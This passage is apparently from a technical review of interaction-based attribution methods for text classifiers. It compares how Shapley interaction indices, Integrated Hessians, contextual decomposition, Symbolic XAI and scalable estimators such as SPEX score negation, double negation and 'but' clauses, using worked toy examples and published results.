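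The adding classifier gets the same three scores. Harris and colleagues intend joint values to measure what a group contributes, not how its members interact, and recommend them as a complement to the indices. They argue that a group should score zero if adding it as a unit never changes the output, whereas an index would give it a negative score if its members each help separately. The drawback is that the scores of all groups up to size k must add up to the output, so each score can be very small. In a film-review network with a vocabulary of 1,004 words, the pair "won't" and "disappointed" scored 6 × 10⁻⁸ in one review.

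*Integrated Directional Gradients* (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021) uses gradients to score phrases from a parse tree instead of arbitrary sets of words. For each phrase, it computes the slope of the output as all the phrase's inputs move together, and averages that slope along the line from the baseline to the real text. It then takes the absolute value and divides it by the total over all phrases. The result is a "dividend" between 0 and 1, which is not a Harsanyi dividend. A phrase's final score is its own dividend plus those of all the smaller phrases inside it.

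Sikdar and colleagues use the slope of a group to represent the importance of its interaction, but the slope from moving several inputs together is just the scaled sum of their separate slopes. A group's value is therefore the sum of its members' integrated gradients divided by the length of the group's input vector. For f = 2g(1 − 2n), with one number per word, the integrated gradients are 0 for "good" and −2 for "not", so the pair gets −2/√2 = −1.41. After normalisation, the dividends are 0 for "good", 0.59 for "not" and 0.41 for the pair. An adding classifier with f = −2n has the same integrated gradients and so the same dividends. The method may well pick out important phrases, but its group scores add no information about interaction to the scores of the single inputs.

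### Second derivatives

A natural way to define an interaction between two inputs is the second derivative, which measures how the slope for one input changes as the other changes. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives. For f = 2g(1 − 2n) = 2g − 4gn, its entry for "good" and "not" is −4. One version that Jumelet and Zuidema describe squares this entry, which gives 16 and loses the sign. Multiplying the entry by the two inputs instead keeps the −4.

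Second derivatives, like slopes at a single point, are zero where the function is flat. Integrated Hessians avoids this problem by applying integrated gradients twice. The first pass gives each word a score that is itself a function of the inputs, 2g − 2gn for "good" and −2gn for "not". When both words are present, these equal 0 and −2, the ordinary integrated gradients scores. The second pass applies integrated gradients to each of these functions.

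| Score being explained | Part due to "good" | Part due to "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "good", total 0 | +1 | −1 |
| "not", total −2 | −1 | −1 |

The interaction appears as −1 in each direction, for a total of −2, which is half of the −4. The other half is in the single-word scores. "Good" by itself adds +2 but is scored +1, and "not" by itself adds 0 but is scored −1.

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, show the same leakage in other functions and in a small transformer that adds integers. A minus sign is like "not" because it has no value until a number follows it, but Integrated Hessians gave it a score of its own.

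Their alternative keeps one word in the text and measures how its attribution changes as other words are added. "Good" has a Shapley value of 2 when it is alone and 0 when "not" is present, so "not" contributes −2 to the score of "good". "Not" has a Shapley value of 0 when it is alone and −2 next to "good", so "good" contributes −2 to the score of "not". Nothing leaks, and the two contributions add up to −4. Baniecki and colleagues prove that, with Shapley values, the two contributions always add up to the Shapley-Taylor score. The same construction works for any attribution method that can be run on masked texts, including relevance propagation.

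It is also meant to show the direction of an influence, which a symmetrical pair score can't do. Ideally, it would show that "not" modifies "good" and not the other way round. The two directions are equal by construction with Shapley values, but they can differ with integrated gradients, for reasons that have little to do with negation. For f = 2g(1 − 2n), both directions are −2. The earlier variant, f = 2g(1 − 2n²), differs from this only when n is between 0 and 1, yet it gives −1.33 for the influence of "not" on "good" and −2.67 for the reverse.

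The scores for the pair are collected below, with those of the classifier that adds 0 for "good" and −2 for "not".

| Method | Reverses "good" | Adds 0 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor index | −4 | 0 |
| Hessian times both inputs | −4 | 0 |
| Shapley-based meta-attributions | −2 in each direction | 0 |
| Integrated Hessians | −1 in each direction | 0 |
| Group ablation | −2 | −2 |
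| Archipelago, once it has formed the group | −2 | −2 |
| Joint Shapley value | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Integrated Directional Gradients, dividend | 0.41 | 0.41 |

All of these numbers are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The methods with 0 in the last column isolate the part of the output that needs both words, though Integrated Hessians recover only half of it. The other methods measure how much the phrase matters, either on its own or as a share of a total. A score can serve as evidence that a model combined the words only if it would be zero for a classifier that just adds up the words' separate effects.

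### Contextual decomposition

All the methods so far treat the classifier as a function from inputs to an output. Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues devised in 2018, works inside the network. They built it for the LSTM, a type of network that reads a text one word at a time and was the standard for language before transformers. After each word t, an LSTM updates two vectors, a cell state c that serves as memory and an output state h:

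cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory to keep, g is the new content, the input gate i sets how much of that content to store, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory to pass on. The network computes all four from the current word, the previous output state and a constant called the bias. Because the gates multiply other quantities, "not" can change the effect of "good" in an LSTM.

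To score a phrase, the algorithm splits both states into a part due to the phrase alone, written β, and a remainder γ that involves other words:

hₜ = βₜ + γₜ and cₜ = βᶜₜ + γᶜₜ

All parts start at zero. At each word the algorithm then has to work out which part of the new state belongs to β.

The obstacle is that the gates bend their inputs. A gate applies a curve to a sum, and the curve of a sum is not the sum of the curves. Murdoch and colleagues therefore replace each curve with a sum of separate contributions, averaging over all the orders in which the terms could be added. For two terms, the contribution of y₁ is

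L(y₁) = ½ [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

This is a Shapley value computed inside a single gate. If y₁ = 1 and y₂ = −2, the output tanh(−1) = −0.76 splits into +0.48 for y₁ and −1.24 for y₂. A gate has at most four terms (the current word, the phrase part of the old state, the remainder of the old state and the bias), so the averaging takes little computation. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they always added the bias first.

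Once every gate is a sum, the algorithm multiplies out the products in the update and assigns each resulting term to β or γ. Products of two phrase contributions go to β, as do products of a phrase contribution and a bias. Any product with a factor from outside the phrase goes to γ, and so does a product of two biases, since it doesn't involve the phrase. The current word counts as a phrase contribution only while the network is reading the phrase. The algorithm then applies the same averaging to tanh(cₜ), multiplies both parts by the output gate and moves on to the next word. At the end of the text, multiplying β by the classifier's final weights gives the phrase's score, and multiplying γ by them gives the contribution of everything else. The two add up to the logit, apart from any constant in the last layer.

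The important choice is to put the cross terms in γ. If a network computed 2g − 4gn directly, with no curves, the phrase "good" would score +2, because 2g lies inside the phrase and −4gn involves an outside word. "Not" would score 0 and "not good" would score −2. This is how the method can score "favorite" as positive in "used to be my favorite", where occlusion can't. Murdoch and colleagues score the negation itself by subtracting the scores of the two parts from the score of the whole, which here gives −2 − 0 − 2 = −4.

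In a real LSTM, the method separates a phrase from the other words less cleanly than the notation implies. Murdoch and colleagues don't split the output gate, which depends on every word read so far, because splitting it brought no improvement. The averaging also lets words outside the phrase affect the size of its contribution. β is therefore the share assigned to the phrase by the method's rules for dividing credit, rather than the value the network would have computed from the phrase alone.

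The method computes its scores from the network's internal arithmetic, so two networks with identical outputs on every text could get different scores. That may be an advantage for anyone who wants an explanation to match the computation, but it also ties the method to a particular architecture. Later researchers extended the method, but Jumelet and Zuidema note that these versions allow interactions only within unbroken stretches of text. They therefore can't score "not" and "good" together in "not very good" without including "very".

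### Asking for "bad without not"

Symbolic XAI (Schnake and colleagues) assigns an interaction term to every set of words and lets the user choose which terms to add up by writing a logical query. The terms can be Harsanyi dividends, which are computed by running the model on masked texts. They can also come from relevance propagation, which follows every path through the network from one token's position to another's. The term for a set is then the total relevance of the paths that pass through all the words in the set and no others.

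A query decides which terms to keep. The query "bad" keeps the terms of all sets that contain "bad". The query "bad AND not" keeps the sets that contain both words, and "bad AND NOT(not)", which in plain English is "bad without not", keeps the sets that contain "bad" and leave out "not". Formally, the relevance of a query q is

A(q) = Σ η(L) · μ(L) · λ(L, q)

where the sum runs over all sets of words L, μ(L) is the interaction term of L, and λ(L, q) is 1 if the set satisfies the query and 0 otherwise. The weights η(L) can all be 1, or the user can choose them so that the relevances of several queries add up to the output. In that case a term that satisfies three of the queries counts for a third in each.

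For "not good" the terms are +2 for "good", 0 for "not" and −4 for the pair. With all weights at 1, the main queries give:

| Query | Terms kept | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | +2, −4 | −2 |
| "not" | 0, −4 | −4 |
| "not" AND "good" | −4 | −4 |
| "good" without "not" | +2 | +2 |
| "not" without "good" | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are the occlusion scores. Group ablation and Archipelago are also special cases. Group ablation adds up every term that contains at least one word of the group, and Archipelago adds up every term that contains only words of the group. Much of the disagreement among methods therefore comes from adding up different terms. The table also describes a negation in readable form: "good" is favourable without "not", "not" has no effect without "good", and together they are strongly unfavourable.

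"Good without not" selects terms in which "not" plays no part. It does not mean that the classifier tested for the absence of "not".

Users may not know what to ask, so Schnake and colleagues also search for queries automatically. They compare each query's pattern of ones and zeros with the list of interaction terms and pick the query with the highest correlation. For "not good", with the logit for "negative" as the target, the terms become −2, 0 and +4. If all three terms count equally, their correlation is 0.94 with "not AND good" and 0.76 with "not" alone, so the search picks the conjunction. The adding classifier has terms 0, 2 and 0, so the search would pick "not without good".

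Real sentences have too many terms and too many possible queries for a complete search. Schnake and colleagues computed terms only for sets of up to four words. When they searched for queries on sentences joined by "but", they allowed only runs of consecutive words and at most two ANDs per query. The top-scoring query is therefore the best only among those allowed, and the correlation measures how well it fits.

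### The cost of counting every combination

The number of word sets doubles with each added word. A text of 20 words has about a million, few enough to run a small classifier on all of them. A 300-word review has 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. Even listing the possible interactions soon becomes unmanageable, because the review has 44,850 pairs, almost 4.5 million triples and nearly 20 billion groups of five. Group ablation needs one model run on the full text and one per pair, but a Shapley interaction index also has to average over all the sets S.

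The shapiq package calculates many of these indices exactly for short texts and estimates them for longer ones. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPEX* that shapiq's benchmark used at most 20 inputs. Their method handles about 1,000. It relies on only a few of the possible interactions being large, which several groups have observed in trained networks.

SPEX first rewrites v as a sum of Fourier terms, in which each word has the value +1 when it is absent and −1 when it is present. For "not good", with x for "not" and y for "good", the four values reduce to v = x − xy. The pair's coefficient of −1 and its dividend of −4 measure the same interaction, and standard formulas convert between them. The problem is to find the few large coefficients without checking every set of words. Kang and colleagues choose which words to mask according to an error-correcting code, which engineers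 use to recover a message from a noisy signal. The outputs of the masked runs serve as the noisy signal, and decoding it reveals which sets of words have large coefficients.

In Kang and colleagues' opening example, "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX identifies "never fails" as a unit. Its running time grows roughly with s · d · n, where s is the number of important interactions, d is the size of the largest and n is the number of words, whereas methods that list every interaction up to size d take time that grows with nᵈ.

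R² measures how accurately an explanation predicts the model's outputs on randomly masked texts. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. By this measure, SPEX reconstructed outputs up to 20% more accurately than word-by-word methods on long inputs. The sentiment model was DistilBERT, a small classifier from 2019.

SPEX still needs tens of thousands of model runs for one text. *ProxySPEX* needs about a tenth as many. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that when a combination of words has a large interaction term, its subsets usually have large terms too. For the strongest interactions in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the subsets with one word fewer were also among the strongest. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked copies of the text, trains an ensemble of small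 trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees.

"Not good" shows why this can work for negation. Averaged over the four texts, the logit is 0 with or without "good", but "not" lowers it from 1 to −1. A tree therefore splits on "not" first, then finds that "good" raises the logit when "not" is absent and lowers it when "not" is present. If neither word changed the average, a tree that chooses one split at a time would have no basis for choosing its first split.

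Butler and colleagues tested the method on film reviews of 256 to 512 words, again with DistilBERT, and on three other tasks. Its explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those of the best word-by-word method, a sparse linear model, and about 200 coefficients were enough to keep almost all of that faithfulness. On the reviews, the method reduced total computing time by a factor of about three. Faithfulness here is measured by R², which reflects how well an explanation predicts the model's outputs on texts with about half the words masked at random. An explanation of a 400-word review could therefore misrepresent the negation in one sentence without changing R² much.

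Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also train trees on masked runs, but improve the next two steps. They derive a faster exact formula for extracting interactions from trees, which lets them use deeper trees. They can then estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them as a correction. Across 54 datasets, including language tasks, their method ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an established regression method, often by orders of magnitude.

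For larger groups of words, the correction's random error grows so quickly that it can make the estimate worse, and Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. Without it, ProxySHAP scales past 1,000 inputs.

Exact answers are harder to get at that size. Thies and colleagues calculated every combination only for up to 25 inputs. For larger problems, they used cases where a shortcut gives the right answer, such as models made of trees. They acknowledge that this may favour a method based on trees, but report that its advantage also holds for other kinds of model. Nobody can list the correct interactions for a transformer on a 300-word review, so the method's accuracy there is an extrapolation.

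With large generative models, each run also takes a lot of computation. Baniecki and colleagues applied their meta-attributions to Gemma 3, an open language model. They computed the attributions exactly for prompts of fewer than 20 tokens and estimated them from samples for longer prompts. They describe this part of their work as a showcase on a few prompts, not a rigorous comparison.

Second derivatives avoid some of the masking, but the matrix that holds them, the Hessian, can be very large. For 512 tokens with vectors of 4,096 numbers each, it would have over four trillion entries. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, estimate parts of the Hessian from its products with random vectors, without writing out the full matrix. They ran the method on texts of 512 tokens, on texts of 2,048 tokens split into overlapping windows, and on models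 of up to 70 billion parameters. For the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, they computed second derivatives only in the last six layers.

HETA combines three quantities for each token: how much attention leads from it to the predicted token, how strongly the output curves as the token's vector changes, and how far the prediction shifts when the token is masked. On one faithfulness test with GPT-J, an open model from 2021, HETA scored 10.3, and none of the nine other methods scored above 2.1. Pramanik and colleagues also report HETA scores between 4.25 and 5.10 on a second test, which subtracts the share of attribution on an irrelevant passage from the share on the relevant one. These scores are harder to interpret because the difference can't exceed 1 if the shares add up to 1, as defined.

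A more basic limit for negation is that HETA scores single tokens, not pairs. Its curvature term also uses only the part of the Hessian that relates a token to itself. In 2g − 4gn, those entries are zero for both words, and the −4 is in the entry for the pair, which HETA does not use. HETA would still give "not" a score through its masking term, much as occlusion does, but that score would not show that "not" had acted on "good".

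## What attributions show on negated sentences

Anyone can check an attribution for an invented classifier against its four logits, but nobody knows in advance what "not" should score for a trained classifier and a natural sentence. Researchers therefore compare attributions with labels that people gave to phrases, the weights of a simpler model, or their own expectations about language. None of these shows how the classifier reached its output, so a mismatch can mean a bad attribution, an unusual classifier or a poor standard of comparison.

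### Positive words inside negative phrases

In 2018, Murdoch and colleagues compared contextual decomposition with four other methods on LSTMs that classified reviews. The other methods were occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and cell decomposition, an older way of dividing up an LSTM's memory. The Yelp model, trained on 560,000 reviews, misclassified 4.6% of new ones. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one, while the other methods all scored "favorite" as neutral or negative.

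To check whether this was typical, Murdoch and colleagues searched the Yelp reviews for phrases of up to five words that had a strong sentiment but contained a shorter phrase with a strong opposite sentiment. They measured sentiment with a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weights for words and short word sequences. They expected positive inner phrases to get positive scores and negative ones to get negative scores. Contextual decomposition clearly separated the two groups, while every other method gave them nearly identical scores. They reported the results as plots, without an error rate.

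Cell decomposition, one of the other methods, scored single words about as well as contextual decomposition. On Yelp reviews, its word scores had a correlation of 0.56 with the weights of a logistic regression, compared with 0.52 for contextual decomposition. It had trouble when a word appeared inside a phrase of the opposite sentiment.

However, using the logistic regression's scores as the reference favours contextual decomposition. The regression gives "my favorite" the same score wherever it occurs, so that score reflects the phrase's own sentiment, which contextual decomposition, unlike occlusion, is designed to isolate. The Yelp test therefore doesn't show which method best describes what the LSTM computed.

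Schnake and colleagues show how much such comparisons depend on the human labels used. They explained a BERT sentiment classifier on 200 samples from each of two film-review datasets. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), annotators had labelled each phrase without seeing the rest of the sentence. In the other dataset, annotators had marked favourable and unfavourable passages while reading the whole review. Schnake and colleagues scored each phrase twice, once using only the interaction terms inside it and once including its interactions with the surrounding text. The first score agreed better with the SST labels and the second with the labels from whole reviews. Both scores came from the same classifier and interaction terms, so the difference in agreement reflects how the annotators read the phrases and doesn't show which score is more faithful.

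### Extracting the negation

Murdoch and colleagues also tried to isolate negation, using an LSTM with 87.2% accuracy on SST. They searched the training set for phrases of fewer than ten words that began with a negation followed by something positive or negative. Their eleven negation cues included "not", "n't", "never", "lacks" and "nothing". They used the human labels to divide the phrases into favourable negations, such as "isn't a bad film", and unfavourable ones, such as "isn't very interesting". For each phrase, they calculated the interaction between the cue and the words it negated.

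Contextual decomposition gave the favourable and unfavourable negations clearly different interaction scores. Both groups' scores were at the outer edges of the distribution for all short phrases, so negations were among the strongest interactions in the LSTM. With occlusion, the two groups' scores overlapped noticeably around zero, which Murdoch and colleagues interpret as a high rate of missed negations.

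Including favourable negations makes this stronger evidence than any test on "not good" alone, because the interaction changed direction with the phrase's meaning, as it should if the LSTM had learned to reverse sentiment. But the phrases came from the training set, so the LSTM could have memorised some of them. Human labels also defined the two groups.

The overlap with occlusion may arise because the method, in its original form, measures changes in log probability, which hardly moves when a classifier is already confident. A strong interaction in the logits could therefore score close to zero. Replacing words with zero vectors also gives the LSTM unfamiliar inputs. The result is a reason to distrust this version of occlusion, but it doesn't prove that every interaction score based on removing words must miss negations.

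Contextual decomposition also produces a vector for each interaction, and similar vectors suggest that the LSTM handles two phrases alike. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull", "never fails" and "without sham", while those of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "never satisfactory". Murdoch and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, but if these lists are typical, the LSTM had learned something more general than a few fixed phrases with "not".

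### Negation words with a constant sign

In *ExSum*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) studied a transformer instead of an LSTM. They used PartitionSHAP to explain a RoBERTa sentiment classifier with 95.6% accuracy on SST, wrote general rules about the attributions, and counted how often each rule held. Negation words such as "not", "n't", "no" and "nothing" almost always had negative scores, whatever the sentence's label or the sentiment of the word they modified.

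They then examined a BERT model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing, this time using LIME. The table compares the scores of negation words with those of words in general. Scores range from −1 to 1, and in the question task a negative score means the word counts against a match.

| Model and method | Predictions | Range of scores | Negation words in range | All words in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
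| RoBERTa, PartitionSHAP | all | −1.0 to 0.002 | 89.5% | 34.9% |
| BERT, LIME | "different meaning" | −0.21 to 0.01 | 90.0% | 64.0% |
| BERT, LIME | "same meaning" | −0.1 to 0.24 | 95.7% | 92.8% |

Negation words stand out in the sentiment task. In the question task, they have a weaker negative tendency, and only when the model predicts that the questions differ. The two rows for BERT differ from the first in model, method and task, so we can't tell which of the three is responsible for the difference in results.

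If the classifier understands "not bad", a negative score for "not" in that phrase is wrong. But the 89.5% figure doesn't prove that the scores were wrong, because if only one negation in ten was favourable, all of those could have had the correct positive score. The exceptions also seem to have been clearly positive, since Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah had to raise the upper limit from 0.002 to 0.1 to get the share above 89.5%. They say that the pattern didn't depend on the modified word, but they give no separate count for phrases like "not bad".

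If the pattern does hold for "not bad", the way Shapley values divide credit probably doesn't fully explain it. Suppose a classifier gives "bad" a logit of −2 and "not bad" a logit of +1. The Shapley value of "not" is then +1.5 if "not" alone has a logit of 0, and it is negative only if that logit is below −3. PartitionSHAP groups words before dividing the credit, so its values can differ, but they also depend on the classifier's output for "not" when other words are masked.

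Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah found that masking biases the scores of words such as "the" and "of". Masking these words makes a sentence ungrammatical, and RoBERTa then predicts a more negative sentiment, so the words get somewhat positive scores. If this bias also affects "not", it should raise that word's score.

If negation words are more common in unfavourable reviews, a classifier can learn to treat "not" as evidence of a negative review, as well as learning to reverse the sentiment of the word after it. A negative score for "not" would then accurately reflect what the classifier learned.

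*Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) offers some support for this from negative affixes such as "un-". Language models labelling the sentiment of single words with these affixes chose "negative" too often and did badly on neutral words. Integrated gradients gave the affixes high scores. The attribution method can't have caused the excess of negative labels, because it was in the models' own output. However, the heatmaps cover only selected words, and integrated gradients showed no clear pattern when the models had to detect negation instead of sentiment.

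I expect a habit learned from the data is the main cause in RoBERTa too. To settle this, we would need to measure the classifier's output for a negation word by itself and count the scores in favourable negations separately.

### A positive "won't"

Harris and colleagues give the example of a review that reads "aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed". In their joint Shapley values, "disappointed" alone scores −2 × 10⁻⁵, but "won't" and "disappointed" together score +6 × 10⁻⁸. Harris and colleagues present this change of sign as the effect of negation.

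Yet "won't" alone scores +6 × 10⁻⁵, three times the size of the negative score for "disappointed". A classifier that only added the two words' scores would also give the pair a positive score. The network is small and classifies about 76% of reviews correctly. Its input lists which words occur but not their order, so it can't distinguish a "won't" that applies to "disappointed" from one that applies to something else in the review.

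"Won't" also scored well across the 100 test reviews, ranking fourth among ten key words that Harris and colleagues took from favourable reviews, behind "terrific", "both" and "excellent". The network may therefore count "won't" as positive in itself, much as RoBERTa may count "not" as negative.

### "That was not bad"

Schnake and colleagues chose the sentence "That was not bad", in which "not" and "bad" seem to depend on each other. Their BERT classifier correctly labels it as positive. Ordinary relevance propagation gives high scores to both words, so a reader might think each is favourable. Their symbolic method gives a high score to the two words together, but little to either without the other.

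A small term for "bad" under relevance propagation doesn't mean that the classifier would score "That was bad" as neutral. Relevance propagation traces the computation for the full sentence, in which "not" has already influenced how the network processes "bad". Harsanyi dividends would probably give "bad" a large term, because that term is the classifier's output when "bad" is the only word left, and a competent sentiment classifier should respond strongly to "bad" without "not".

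The symbolic explanation is the more informative of the two about what happened in this sentence, but attributions vary a great deal between sentences. In one of the reviews that Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah examined, "memorable" scored 0.48. Even more positive words, such as "flawless", scored at least that high only 3.1% of the time.

### When the model seems to ignore the negation

Amara and colleagues tested attributions on sentence pairs that differed in a negation, using Mistral 7B, an open language model from 2023. The sentences were unfinished and averaged about 5.5 tokens, and the model had to predict the next word. In 90 of the 267 pairs, it predicted the same word with and without the negation. For example, it predicted "super" after both "A mom is a" and "A mom is not a".

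Amara and colleagues reasoned that a good method should give similar explanations when the predictions are the same and different ones when they differ. They ranked the words of each sentence by score, left out the negation so both lists had the same length, and measured how similar the lists were. SyntaxShap distinguished the two kinds of pair better than LIME, occlusion, sampled Shapley values and PartitionSHAP.

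This count covers a dataset, but it provides little evidence about negation words because the comparison excludes them. The expectation behind it is also debatable, because a model may compute the same next word in different ways. For example, "not" can greatly change the probability of "super" even if "super" remains the most likely next word.

In a second test, Amara and colleagues collected 22 sentences in which Mistral 7B's prediction didn't fit the negation. For example, it completed "A father is not a" with "father". They expected the negation word to be unimportant in these sentences, but SyntaxShap ranked it first in more than 80% of them. Random scores would do so less than 20% of the time in sentences of this length. The researchers took the high ranking as a sign that the model's reasoning differs from what people expect.

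That may be true, but the model didn't necessarily ignore "not". Zhou and colleagues found in 2026, with other prompts, that a negation can move a model's logits in the right direction but not far enough to change the answer. "Not" might even have made "father" more likely, since people write sentences like "A father is not a father until he holds his child". Importance ranks don't show the direction of an effect. Comparing the probability of "father" with and without "not" would show whether "not" changed it and in which direction, but not how the model used the word.

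The same doubt applies to the newer models that Yoon and colleagues tested, which also often kept their original answers when a question was negated. If an attribution method gives "not" a high score in such a case, the method may be wrong, or "not" may have influenced the model too weakly to change its answer. A person's judgment of what the model should have done can't determine which explanation is correct.

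### Larger models and longer texts

Running every combination of words through a large model takes so much computation that researchers tend to use bigger units. Chen and Guo used GPT-5.2 in 2026 to rate the risks that companies describe in their annual reports, and treated all the text under one heading as a single feature. A typical report has about five headings, so an exact calculation needs only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, although each heading may cover several pages.

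GPT-5.2 gave a risk score of 10 out of 10 to Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022, the year before the bank collapsed. The Shapley values were 4.04 points for credit risks and 2.75 for market and liquidity risks. Chen and Guo consider this reasonable because the report stressed both, and rising interest rates and withdrawals contributed to the collapse. They therefore judge the attributions by financial knowledge, and also check whether removing the highest-scoring sections changes the rating most.

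None of this tests negation. Each section gets a single score, so an explanation could look sensible even if GPT-5.2 had misread a sentence such as "we do not expect further losses". The word-level examples in the main part of the paper, such as "strong" and "stable" earnings, contain no negation.

### Scope and double negation

A classifier has to recognise a negation and work out its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. In "The film is not long, and the cast is good", "not" applies to "long" but not to "good". If the classifier handles the sentence correctly, a good interaction method should find a strong joint effect for "not" and "long" and almost none for "not" and "good". Murdoch and colleagues scored negation cues only with the words those cues negated, so their test can't show whether a method would also report interactions with words outside the negation's scope.

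Researchers studying negation scope have often looked inside the model instead. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes an experiment on attention in BERT. Attention is the set of weights with which each token draws information from the others. Before any training on scope, several groups of these weights linked words within a negation's scope to the cue better than a simple distance-based rule did. Training BERT to identify scope improved the average result. The experiment compared attention with linguistic annotations, and attention to "not" doesn't show that a sentiment classifier used the word to reverse sentiment.

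Newer models also differ in how they represent the negation cue and its context. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports an internal feature in Gemma-3-4B that responds to negation words, one in Llama-3.1-8B that responds to words in negated contexts, and one in Qwen3.5-9B that responds to both.

To capture double negation, an attribution method needs more than a correct score for a pair of words. "Never fails", which Murdoch and colleagues found among the neighbours of "not bad", has only one negation cue, followed by an unfavourable word. "Isn't without charm" has two cues, and the second reversal undoes the first. Suppose a classifier gives "charm" alone a logit of 2, "charm" with either cue a logit of −2, all three words together a logit of 2, and any text without "charm" a logit of 0.

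| Words | Shapley value or interaction index | Harsanyi dividend |
|---|---|---|
| "charm" | 0.67 | 2 |
| "isn't" | 0.67 | 0 |
| "without" | 0.67 | 0 |
| "isn't" and "charm" | 0 | −4 |
| "without" and "charm" | 0 | −4 |
| "isn't" and "without" | 4 | 0 |
| all three | 8 | 8 |

The Shapley values look like those of three mildly favourable words. The pair scores are no more helpful, because each cue's joint effects with "charm" cancel, as in the earlier three-player game. Only the dividends show both steps. Each cue subtracts 4 when it is alone with "charm", and the two cues together with "charm" add 8.

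## What attributions show on contrast, concession and irony

"Not" usually changes the meaning of a few nearby words, while "but" can change how much a whole clause counts. In "dull but moving", the praise should outweigh the criticism, even though "dull" keeps its ordinary meaning. An attribution for such a sentence has to show how the classifier treated the outweighed clause.

### How often the second clause decides

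Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, turned the usual reading of "but" into a rule that a sentence of the form A-but-B should have the same sentiment as clause B. About 15% of the sentences in their three review datasets contained "but".

They used the rule to correct a network's predictions. The correction adds 6(p − 0.5) to the logit of the whole sentence, where p is the network's probability that clause B alone is positive. If the network rates the sentence 30% likely to be positive but clause B alone 90% likely, the correction adds 2.4 to the logit, which raises the sentence's probability to about 83%. A second technique, distillation, trains the network to match its own corrected predictions.

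Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, repeated the experiment with 100 random starting points, because the score from a single run depends heavily on where it starts. The same network design scored from 83.5% to 87.2%. On average, the plain network classified 80.3% of the A-but-B sentences correctly. Distillation alone raised this to 82.2%, and the correction alone raised it to 89.6%.

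The correction produced a large gain because the network often didn't follow the rule. It often judged clause B correctly by itself but got the whole sentence wrong. An attribution that gives clause A a lot of weight may therefore be accurate for this network.

The rule helps less when a network's word vectors depend on context. Krishna and colleagues replaced the fixed word vectors with ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. When they trained on whole sentences only, accuracy on A-but-B sentences rose from 78.7% to 86.5%, and adding the correction did not significantly improve it further. The measured distance between the network's predictions and the corrected ones fell from 0.27 to 0.13.

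People don't always follow the rule either. Krishna and colleagues asked nine people to rate each of 447 test sentences that contained "but" or a negation, with 0 for negative, 0.5 for neutral and 1 for positive. For "the fight scenes are fun, but it grows tedious", seven of the nine chose neutral, and the average was 0.5. In another sentence, the film *Wasabi* is slight but should go down well with popcorn. That sentence's official label is positive, as the rule predicts, but the raters' average was 0.22. On the sentences where the raters agreed most, the correction lowered the networks' average accuracy.

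The rule also depends on the kind of text. Gupta, Robles-Kelly and Bouadjenek (2020), in *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning*, had the network learn from clause B alone. Accuracy on A-but-B sentences rose from 79.0% to 88.7% in one set of film reviews and from 74.0% to 76.7% in another, but fell from 73.1% to 69.2% in product reviews. The last two differences are within or close to the margin of error. Still, the rule might fail on a product review such as "the sound is excellent but the case is grey", where the opinion is in clause A.

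### Two answers for the first clause

In "It is easy to love her, but her choices are hard to understand", the score for the first clause (A) could defensibly reflect either its meaning on its own, which is favourable, or its effect in the sentence, which depends on the classifier. The table compares three invented classifiers. All of them give a logit of 3 to clause A alone, −3 to "but" with the second clause (B), and 0 to an empty text.

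| Classifier | Logit of the sentence | Clause A on its own | Effect of A in the sentence | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two clauses | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Uses only clause B | −3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Finds criticism more convincing after praise | −4 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

Clause A's own score, 3, shows whether the classifier recognised the praise, and the clause's effect shows what drove the verdict. The effect is the change in the logit when clause A is added to the rest. Subtracting the clause's own score from it gives the joint term of the two clauses (0, −3 and −4). An explanation that reports the own score and the joint term therefore answers both questions. The Shapley value is halfway between the own score and the effect, and answers neither question.

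Clause A scores 3 for all of these classifiers, so a test that accepts only the first answer can't distinguish them. The test checks whether a method can isolate a clause, but not whether the method shows how the classifier handled "but".

The word "but" can also be treated as a player of its own. Suppose a classifier ignores everything before "but" when the word is present and adds the clauses' scores when it is absent. The Shapley values are then 1.5 for clause A, −1.5 for "but" and −3 for clause B. Clause A gets a positive score even though the classifier follows the rule perfectly. As with "not good", this happens because "but" cancels clause A, and the Shapley calculation splits the joint term of −3 equally between them.

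Human labels favour different methods depending on whether the annotators saw the whole review. Phrases in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) were labelled without context, so a favourable clause A is labelled positive even in a negative review. These labels favour a method that reports a clause's own meaning. Passages that annotators marked while reading whole reviews favour a method that reports a clause's effect, because those annotators would have had no reason to mark a favourable clause A in a negative review.

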